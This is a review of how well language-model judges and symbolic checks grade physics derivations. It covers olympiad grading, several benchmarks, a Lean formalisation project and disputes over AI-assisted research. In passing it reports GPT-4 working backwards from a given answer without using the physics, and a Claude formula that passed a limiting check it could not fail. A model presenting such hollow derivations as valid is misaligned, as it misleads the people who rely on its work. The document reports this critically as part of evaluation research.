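Pathak and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 as a judge where small differences in marks matter. It graded 520 handwritten scripts from two stages of the Indian Physics Olympiad and a university course in quantum mechanics. It had the official marking schemes, with their rules for partial credit and carried-forward errors, but not the official marks. After studying the disagreements with the official marks, the researchers ran the grading again with revised instructions that required the model to work page by page and point to the evidence for each mark.

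The model's total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, and in both rounds its top five candidates in the final selection camp were the five the examiners had chosen. But its marks for individual parts of questions were less accurate.

| Comparison with the official mark | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark, all 7,058 parts | 63% | 70% |
| More than one mark apart, all parts | 13% | 7% |
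| Same mark, parts with partial credit | 24.6% | 32.8% |

The last row is the most relevant to step grading. When the examiner gave partial credit for a part, GPT-5.5 gave exactly the same mark only about a third of the time, even after the revision, though it usually gave some partial credit (86% of cases in the second round). Totals can still agree closely because errors on individual parts often cancel out over a long exam.

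The second-round results may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers revised the instructions after seeing errors on the same scripts. No one independently re-marked the scripts by hand, so it isn't known how often a second physicist would have given exactly the same partial credit.

GPT-5.5 tended to mark generously. In the second round it gave some credit to 20% of the parts that examiners had marked zero. It sometimes gave credit for plausible symbols or diagrams, or for a correct-looking answer despite serious errors in the reasoning. It also applied the rules for carried-forward errors differently from the examiners. Its marks for derivations differed from the official ones by an average of 9.1% of the marks available, compared with 7.6% for numerical questions.

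Some disagreements came from the marking scheme. For one question, it offered half a mark for the correct shape of a temperature-entropy graph without stating how the lines should curve. GPT-5.5 often gave the half mark to graphs that curved the wrong way, although the model solution it had been given included the correct graph. After the researchers specified the curvature in the scheme, it stopped doing so in the cases they had identified. A model judge may need a list of the physically important features of a graph, which examiners already know.

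The model also reported its confidence, which helps decide what a person should check first. For the selection camp, it reported being confident about 1,724 of 1,898 parts and did not flag them for review. But for 87 of those parts, its marks differed from the official marks by more than one mark.

#### Results by type of question

The Durham study compared five language models with human markers. The people who set the exam questions marked the answers to them. Earlier language models wrote the answers, so the mistakes may differ from those students make. The ranges below run from the best of the five models to the worst.

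| Answers | What the judge could consult | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | No solution | 20–25% | 0.61–0.69 |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | No solution | 9–19% | 0.72–0.85 |
| The same 1,151 | Correct solution | 7–11% | 0.82–0.89 |
| The same 1,151 | False solution | 22–38% | 0.59–0.74 |

Human markers differed from the majority verdict on the school and textbook answers by 5% on average. The best judge differed by 7% when given a correct solution. The human figure somewhat understates disagreement because each marker's own vote counted towards the majority.

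Yeadon and colleagues made the false solutions by having a model flip a sign, change a number by a factor of ten or make a similar alteration. The judges then penalised correct answers for differing from the false solution, which shows that they relied on it instead of working out the physics. A formula matcher would be at least as vulnerable, but a false solution can't affect an algebra check, because the check doesn't use a reference.

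A small average error can be misleading. When the researchers gave the judges sample essays with marks, the judges' average error fell to between 3 and 6 marks out of 100, but their ranking of the essays still had almost no correlation with the human ranking. The samples had brought their marks closer to those people tend to give without helping them tell better essays from worse ones. On scientific plots, where the judges also saw the notebook that led up to each plot, the rank correlation was above 0.83.

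Language-model judges have improved quickly. In tests at University College London in March 2025, a linear fit to the marks given by OpenAI's o1 predicted a score of about 88% for a solution that deserved zero. The best model tested, o3-mini-high, was off by 11.3% on average. Donaldson and colleagues report that models from late 2025 agree much better with human markers but still struggle to give partial credit for flawed or incomplete reasoning.

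#### Grading without a fixed scheme

Each of PhysElite's three judges divides a response into its main steps and then grades them, instead of following a list of marks. This lets a solver take any valid route, but the judges may divide the same response differently. A grade of 0.5 means the right idea with a local slip, a missing condition or incomplete execution. The final score is the average over the three judges.

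The averaged scores differed from the experts' scores by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics, on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons appear to use one score per response, which can hide disagreements about individual steps. If a judge gives three steps 1, 0 and 0.5, and an expert gives each of them 0.5, both averages are 0.5.

Grading steps can change which model looks best. Grok-4.2 gave the most correct answers (33.7%), ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (28.1%), but Opus 4.6 had the higher step score, 49.6 against 47.6.

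Xu and colleagues describe a dispute between a judge and an expert over how much a solver has to explain. Two identical balls of mass m and specific heat c, at temperatures T₀ and 2T₀, touch inside an insulated container. For each ball the solver used ΔS = mc ln(T_f/T_i), where T_i and T_f are the initial and final temperatures. It correctly found a final temperature of 3T₀/2 and a total entropy change of mc ln(9/8).

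GPT-5.2 gave the entropy step a score of 0.5 because the response didn't describe the reversible path on which the formula depends. Heat flow from a hot ball to a cold one is irreversible, so using the formula does need some justification. The expert gave the step a score of 1. The entropy change depends only on the initial and final states, and the formula is already derived from a reversible path between them, so a solver can use it directly.

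The disagreement is about what a solver may take for granted, so no symbolic check would settle it. The dimensions are right, ln(3/2) + ln(3/4) equals ln(9/8), and the same method gives zero for two balls that start at the same temperature. Examiners also have different rules about what a solver may take for granted. In London, models often lost marks on one question for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave.

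### Where symbolic checks and physicists should differ

None of these figures gives the precision or recall of a unit, limit or algebra check against physicists' marks for individual steps. The results for RLAWM's checker and for the SymPy verifier on TPBench don't either, because both are based on final answers. But the way the checks work and the graded examples above suggest where the checks would agree with a physicist.

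| Type of step | Symbolic checks | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra slip | Usually reject | Takes off marks |
| Correct algebra from an earlier wrong line | Accept | Often gives part of the marks |
| Correct working, miscopied into the answer box | Reject | May give full marks |
| Number misread from a graph | Accept | Takes off marks |
| Wrong law, correctly worked through | Usually accept | Takes off marks |
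| Required part left out | Nothing to test | Takes off marks |
| Correct step in mathematics that SymPy can't handle | Undecided | Gives full marks |
| Correct formula without an explanation | Accept | Depends on the examiner |

In one of the olympiad scripts, a candidate derived the energy of a charged system correctly but lost a factor of two when copying the result into the summary box. Both the examiner and GPT-5.5 gave full marks. An algebra check would correctly find that the two lines disagree, but its rejection would count as a false alarm when measured against the examiner's mark.

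An algebra check could help a judge most with follow-through, where a step works correctly from an earlier wrong result. In one PhysElite problem, a gas expands from volume V₀/2 and pressure P₀ to volume V₀ and pressure P₀/2, along a straight line on a graph of pressure against volume. In the formula for the heat absorbed per unit of volume, the response has 27P₀/4 where it should have 21P₀/4. GPT-5.2 gave this step 0. The next step integrates the wrong formula and gets 9P₀V₀/8 instead of 3P₀V₀/8. GPT-5.2 gave this step 0 as well, though an algebra check would accept it because the integration is correct.

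In another problem, a response misread the spacing of the peaks in a spectrum, then used the wrong value in an otherwise correct calculation of a film's thickness. This time GPT-5.2 gave the calculation 0.5. In both cases, an algebra check could show that the later step follows from the earlier one. The examiner or judge would then only have to decide how much credit that deserves.

A test against known physics could also have revealed the error in the gas problem without a reference solution. The product of pressure and volume is the same at both ends of the line, so the gas finishes at its starting temperature and internal energy. The heat it absorbs must therefore equal the work it does. The response correctly calculated the work as 3P₀V₀/8 but gave the heat as 9P₀V₀/8.

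Xu and colleagues sorted 100 wrong responses from Opus 4.6 by type of error. Their breakdown may help estimate how often symbolic checks could catch the errors that physicists mark down.

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading the physical situation | 31% |
| Using the wrong law, or using a law where it doesn't hold | 25% |
| Algebra | 18% |
| Incomplete derivation | 13% |
| Geometry or reading a diagram | 8% |
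| Arithmetic, substitution or unit conversion | 6% |

If symbolic checks caught every error in algebra and arithmetic and nothing else, they would find about a quarter of the flawed solutions. The share could be higher, since some wrong laws lead to mismatched dimensions or fail in a known limit. It could also be lower. In one response, Opus 4.6 used 18.0 m instead of 18.0 cm for the radius of an electron's path, which a dimensional check would miss.

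An experiment in which the model could use tools gives a similar estimate. Xu and colleagues let Opus 4.6 run Python, including SymPy, while it worked on 400 of the problems. Its answer score rose by 15.0 percentage points and its step score by 9.3. If it would have solved about 28% of these problems without tools, as it did on the full benchmark, the tools fixed roughly a fifth of its failures. The sample was weighted towards numerical answers and equations, where such tools help most, so the share on the full benchmark would probably be smaller.

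## Physical justification that the checks leave unverified

Suppose every step of a derivation passes the unit, limit and algebra checks. To conclude that the derivation is right, we need four premises:

1. The checks tested everything that the result depends on.
2. A step that passes is correct mathematics.
3. The equations at the start describe the situation in the problem.
4. The last line answers the question that the problem asked.

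The first premise is often false, because a check can only test what the solver wrote down. The second is close to true when the checks overlap. For example, the wrong formula 2gh/(1+β²) passes the unit check and three limit checks but fails an algebra check against line 1. The third and fourth premises are about a ball and a slope, and algebra can't establish them.

Errors (d) and (e) break the third premise. Each derivation is a correct proof about a different situation. The proof in (d) applies to a hollow ball, and the proof in (e) applies to a slope with enough friction for rolling.

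A program could catch (e) with one more line that compares the slope's friction coefficient with the minimum a solid sphere needs to roll. On a 30° slope, that minimum is (2/7) tan 30°, or about 0.165, and a frictionless slope has a coefficient of zero. The program doesn't make the comparison because the solver didn't write the condition. There is no similar condition for (d), because someone has to read the word "solid" in the problem and connect it with β = 2/5.

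### What someone still has to judge

The table sorts the remaining physical justification into seven classes. Every mistake in the last column can pass the unit, limit and algebra checks.

| Class | What someone has to judge | A mistake with the rolling ball |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of law | Does this law govern the situation? | Conserving mechanical energy while the ball skids |
| Conditions for its use | Does the situation meet the law's conditions? | Using the rolling formula without friction, error (e) |
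| Unstated assumptions | What did the solver take for granted? | Ignoring air resistance for a beach ball |
| Approximations | Is the small quantity small enough? | Using 2gh(1−β) for a solid sphere |
| Identification of variables | Does each symbol stand for the right thing? | Using the hollow sphere's β, error (d) |
| Boundary conditions | What happens at the start and at the edges? | Assuming a start from rest when someone pushed the ball |
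| Interpretation | Does the result mean what the solver takes it to mean? | Giving v as the speed of the top of the ball, which is 2v |

The classes overlap. Error (e), for example, could also count as a wrong choice of law. The groundedness score of Zi and colleagues mainly concerns the choice of law and the identification of variables. RLAWM's reward for premises covers more but needs a reference set of premises for comparison.

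### Working backwards from the answer

A solver given the final equation can reach it through algebra without using the physics. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) studied this with GPT-4 in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*. They took 60 derivations from Wikipedia, expanded them to roughly one operation per step, and split them into 218 short derivations. Each prompt gave the premises and the final equation, and GPT-4 had to write the steps between them.

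The researchers then deleted one or two of the premises, so GPT-4 had to supply the missing physics or derive the result another way. They marked 300 of the resulting derivations by hand.

| Premises removed | Derivations marked correct |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| One | 73% |
| Two | 57% |

These marks are for mathematics. The markers were deliberately lenient about physics and expected professional physicists to give lower scores. In one derivation, the main idea was to set kinetic energy equal to work and solve for the speed. GPT-4 never introduced kinetic energy and worked backwards from the final equation, but the markers counted the derivation as correct.

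In another derivation, GPT-4 had to show that σ², the variance of a particle's momentum, equals ⟨g|g⟩, the inner product of a quantum state |g⟩ with itself. It already had an integral for σ², so it set ⟨g| equal to the whole integral and |g⟩ equal to 1, which makes the product σ² as required. But |g⟩ determines ⟨g|, so a solver can't choose the two separately. An algebra program that treats them as unrelated symbols would still accept every line.

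GPT-4 made physics errors even with the full prompt, so missing premises don't explain all of them. It derived Gauss's law, which relates electric fields to charges, through a step that holds only if the field and the charge density are the same everywhere. Because the law is true, comparing the result with an answer key wouldn't reveal the error. In another derivation, GPT-4 used two equations that can both hold only if the order of position and momentum doesn't matter, which contradicts Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

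SymPy could catch that last mistake if someone declared that position and momentum don't commute, meaning that their order matters. The user has to supply this physical assumption because SymPy treats symbols as commuting by default.

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the examples still show what an algebra check can miss.

### Solving a more familiar problem

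A model can also replace the given problem with a more common textbook one. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 problems written by active researchers in condensed matter theory, the physics of large numbers of interacting particles. A program graded only the final answers. GPT-5 solved 30% of the problems, the average over 17 models was 11.4%, and 18 problems were solved by none of them. Much stronger models have appeared since October 2025, but the paper's case studies are more informative than its scores.

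One problem concerns a lattice of nine sites. Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two. The problem specifies three symmetries (translation, fourfold rotation and time reversal) and rules out any others. The task is to count the separate blocks they divide the system's states into. Gemini 2.5 Pro added the assumption that the number of electrons is conserved. Gemini 2.5 Flash assumed that the number always stays even or always stays odd.

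An extra conservation law changes which states belong together, so it can change the count. Textbooks commonly assume such a law, but the assumption fails in the usual description of superconductors. Pan and colleagues conclude that models often turn a hard problem into a more standard one by changing its assumptions. Their evidence here is one problem and two models, which is too little to show how often that happens. The step checks would be little help, because the answer is a whole number without units and the counting may follow correctly from the added assumption.

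Another problem is whether a self-propelled particle obeys the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which links a system's response to a small push with its spontaneous fluctuations. This particle does, because it turns in a special way that gives it the Boltzmann distribution, the distribution of thermal equilibrium, and that is enough for the theorem to hold. Self-propelled particles often violate the theorem, and the four models quoted in the paper all wrongly applied that general rule to this one. They stated the rule in words, so an algebra check would have had no equation to test.

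Sometimes the premise is the meaning of a phrase. A third problem asks for the lowest energy per site of electrons on a triangular lattice "at half filling". Two electrons on the same site cost an energy U₀, and each pair on neighbouring sites costs U₁. Three Gemini models took half filling to mean one electron per site and used a pattern of sites with zero, one and two electrons, which gives an energy of U₀/3 + 2U₁ per site.

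The reference answer is U₁/2, from stripes with no doubly occupied sites. This value fits half an electron per site, where half the sites hold one electron and each of those has two occupied neighbours. With one electron per site, stripes would have an energy of U₀/2 + 2U₁, higher than that of the models' pattern. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure to weak geometric reasoning, but the models' arithmetic was correct for the lattice they assumed, and they may have interpreted "half filling" differently.

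### Approximations and boundaries

*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* warns that models may use perturbation theory without checking that its conditions hold. Perturbation theory starts from an exactly solvable system and adds the effect of a small disturbance. The paper illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

A system with two energy levels, 0 and Δ, makes the danger concrete. A disturbance of strength λ couples the levels and pushes the lower one down. The exact energy of the lower level and the usual approximation are

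E = ½[Δ − √(Δ² + 4λ²)] ≈ −λ²/Δ.

| λ | Exact energy | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1Δ | −0.0099Δ | −0.0100Δ |
| Δ | −0.618Δ | −1.000Δ |

The approximation is 1% off in the first row and 62% off in the second. In both rows it has the dimension of energy, tends to zero as λ does, and matches the series SymPy would produce. A program could compare λ with Δ if given their values, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

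Boundary conditions can change an answer just as much. For a particle of mass m in a box of width L with hard walls, the wavefunction must vanish at both walls, so the lowest energy is π²ħ²/(2mL²). A solver who instead requires the wavefunction to join up with itself, as on a ring of length L, gets a lowest energy of zero. Both wavefunctions satisfy the same equation inside the box, so substituting them back into it doesn't detect the wrong boundary condition.

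There is little evidence on how often models get boundaries wrong. In *CMT-Benchmark*, 15 of the 17 models solved none of the problems about a numerical method for chains of quantum particles, where boundary effects matter. But those problems also test other skills, and the paper doesn't separate the causes of failure.

### A borrowed formula in a research calculation

In research, even an expert can miss a wrong starting equation. In *vibe physics*, Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics, his specialty, using only text prompts. The account appears on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

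The calculation concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the overall shape formed by the particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the project aimed to correct the prediction there. The correction depended on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that can be calculated separately.

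Claude's factorization formula was wrong because Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first, because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm where the problem was. Once he told Claude to derive the faulty part from first principles, Claude corrected it and recalculated the results.

Schwartz doesn't report running a unit or algebra check on the faulty formula. It could well have passed both, since a formula for a similar system is likely to have the right dimensions, and later lines can follow correctly from it.

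Two types of test against known physics did expose other mistakes. Schwartz had Claude compare the results with simpler calculations in the limits where the two should agree, and check that predictions didn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale. Claude could run a test in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to run.

One of Claude's formulas passed a limiting-case check that it could not have failed. The formula multiplies the old prediction by a correction factor, so it gives the old prediction when the factor is 1, whether or not the expression for the factor is right. Claude admitted that the formula didn't contain the actual physics.

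Agreement between models wasn't a reliable substitute for expertise either. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations and found a few cases where all three had missed the same terms.

Overall, he considers the paper a valuable contribution with a new factorization theorem, and the project took two weeks instead of the usual year. He also found that he had to check every step himself.

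### A dispute over what a condition tests

Experts can also disagree about what a published calculation means. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear without violating relativity. In a nonlinear version, unlike in ordinary quantum mechanics, the operator that drives a system's evolution depends on the system's current state.

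In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea. Hsu used some model instances to generate steps and others to verify them. The paper passed peer review at *Physics Letters B*, but Hsu warns that such models confabulate and need human oversight.

GPT-5's idea was to use the known requirement of relativity that predictions must not depend on how spacetime is sliced into moments. Many slicings are possible because observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation moves a slice forward one point at a time. If two points are too far apart for light to travel between them, it must not matter which one moves first.

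Hsu applied this order test to a nonlinear term of the form λ⟨O(x)⟩O(x), where O(x) is a quantity at the point x and ⟨O(x)⟩ is its average in the current state.

1. The test produces a condition made of commutators, which are differences such as AB − BA, and of terms for how a change at one point affects the average at another.
2. If quantities at distant points commute, so that AB − BA = 0, every term vanishes and the test is passed.
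3. Hsu argues that nonlinear evolution doesn't keep distant quantities commuting, so the test can fail at later times.

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi rejects the third step. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the equation remains compatible with relativity, and Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, gives a more general proof. For any particular starting state, the average ⟨O⟩ at each moment is just a number. The evolution then has the same form as in ordinary quantum mechanics, with an operator U that satisfies UU† = 1, and a quantity A becomes U†AU. For two distant quantities A and B,

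(U†AU)(U†BU) − (U†BU)(U†AU) = U†(AB − BA)U = 0,

so they still commute. SymPy could confirm this line easily. The harder part was noticing that U may depend on the starting state without losing the property that the proof needs.

In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) makes a different objection, that the order test checks the wrong property. The test accepts terms that depend on one place at a time and rejects terms that link distant places, whether or not they are nonlinear, so it tests locality. The real obstacle to nonlinear quantum mechanics, which Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified about 35 years ago, involves entangled particles.

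In Oppenheim's example, two physicists, Alice and Bob, share a pair of particles with opposite spins. Before any measurement, Bob's average spin ⟨Z⟩ is 0, so a nonlinear term λ⟨Z⟩Z has no effect on his particle. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's is down, ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1, and the term takes effect immediately, however far away he is. The order test doesn't detect this because it doesn't include measurements.

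The two critics also disagree with each other about whether a test of relativity has to include measurement, which is a question of interpretation. Diósi accepts that measurements on entangled particles would allow signals faster than light, but holds that the equation itself still satisfies relativity. Oppenheim counts the same effect as a violation.

Hsu defended the approach in a reply below Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He points to a nonlinear model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, and understands them to believe that it avoids the older objection. Because the model fails the new conditions, Hsu suggests that those conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. He adds that the question is worth re-examining because physicists still propose nonlinear models. Oppenheim answers in the paper that the older objection still applies to Kaplan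 and Rajendran's model.

Another objection is that Hsu's derivation assumes, without stating it, that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation is well defined for a wavefunction. A result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan suggests that it may not be. In an exchange on Nirmalya Kajuri's blog, Hsu replied that their result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas the order test uses only tiny changes. Kajuri then consulted Varadarajan, who said that the tiny changes are the problem. Hsu suggested that the difficulty might disappear in a theory with a finite number of degrees of freedom, and Kajuri found this plausible.

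When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, none of them found the flaw he describes until he prompted them towards it.

Other AI-assisted results have fared better. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and that an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists involved then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

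### Can physics be formalised too?

One remedy for unwritten laws and conditions is to write them in Lean, the proof language that Bobbin and colleagues used for dimensional analysis. *Lean4Physics* introduces Lean4PHYS, a framework that does this for college-level and competition problems. It has a library of units and physical laws, and a benchmark of 200 problems that people turned into Lean statements for a model to prove.

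One of the statements appears to describe a body circling inside a spherical bowl of radius R, at an angle θ from the bottom. Its hypotheses include the following, where N is the force from the bowl, f is friction and r = R sin θ:

- N sin θ − f cos θ = mv²/r
- N cos θ + f sin θ = mg

The model must prove that if friction is at its limit, f = μN, then

v² = gR sin θ (sin θ − μ cos θ)/(cos θ + μ sin θ).

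Dividing the first hypothesis by the second gives the result. The physics was in choosing those two equations, which people had already done. One expert wrote each statement and at least two others verified it. Even with this help, the best model tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved only 40.5% of the statements with 16 attempts at each. Models have since become much better at writing proofs.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) argue more broadly for formalisation in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*. They say that AI now produces in minutes derivations that experts may need days to examine. Once a derivation is in Lean, nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Lean also requires the author to state every assumption the proof uses, and tracks where each one is used.

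Formalisation has exposed an error that many experts overlooked. The two-Higgs-doublet model adds a second Higgs field to particle physics, and a widely cited 2006 paper gives a condition for the model's potential energy to be stable. Krippendorf and colleagues report that formalisation in Lean showed this condition to be insufficient in a marginal case.

A much simpler potential shows how that can happen. Let V = ax⁴ + bx². If a is positive, V has a lowest value whatever b is. If a is negative, V falls without limit. V also falls without limit when a = 0 and b is negative. A person can easily overlook this last case and conclude that a ≥ 0 guarantees stability, but Lean won't accept a proof that omits it.

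#### The rolling ball in Lean

Formalisation could also catch error (e). Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle in Lean as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, so nobody can create a particle without that proof. A library could define a rolling body in the same way and require a proof that μ is large enough for rolling. On a frictionless slope no such proof exists, so the derivation would fail.

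This only works if the solver uses that definition and enters μ = 0. A solver who overlooks the word "frictionless" and enters μ = 0.3 can complete the proof on a 30° slope. Error (d) is similar, because the library can store β for both kinds of sphere but the solver still has to pick the right entry.

Contradictory hypotheses are another danger. Suppose a formal statement says that the slope is frictionless and that the ball starts from rest and rolls down without slipping. These hypotheses can't all be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the ball reaches 3.13 m/s, 3.70 m/s or 300 m/s. To rule this out, someone has to prove separately that at least one system satisfies all the hypotheses.

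#### Definitions are harder than proofs

Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physics, and whether its assumptions suit the system. Lean checks only the first. The other two need scientific judgement, and sometimes an experiment.

They report that AI is weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. A model may define something too narrowly, or add an assumption that makes the proof easier, and Lean gives no error in either case. AI also writes formal physics much faster than people can review it, so there are now large collections of Lean code whose definitions almost nobody has checked.

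Their partial remedy is for physicists to test a new definition by proving that it has the expected symmetries and gives the known results in special cases and limits. A wrong definition is unlikely to pass many such tests, but a finite number of them can't rule it out, as with the limits of the rolling-ball formula.

### Why there is no single percentage

None of these studies measures how much of a derivation's physical justification goes unchecked. The closest figures are counts of errors by type, such as PhysElite's, but they don't show how many of those errors a unit or limit check would have caught.

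The share of a derivation that consists of physical justification would depend heavily on the problem. In the rolling-ball derivation, three of the five lines are modelling steps. In the olympiad sled problem, half the marks are for representing the situation and choosing concepts. In Lean4PHYS, people have already written the laws into the hypotheses, so the solver has hardly any left to choose. Counting lines also misses unstated reasons, such as why air resistance doesn't matter.

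The percentage would also depend on the model. Suppose a model makes 20 algebra errors and 20 errors of physical judgement on a set of problems. If its successor makes five algebra errors and the same 20 errors of judgement, the share due to judgement rises from 50% to 80%, although the successor's physical judgement is no worse.

It would be more informative to plant errors of each class in correct derivations and report how many pass the checks. Gull and colleagues did something like this with misstated rules, but those cover only some of the classes in the table. A fuller experiment would need physicists to agree on which reasons a derivation has to give, and examiners already differ on that.
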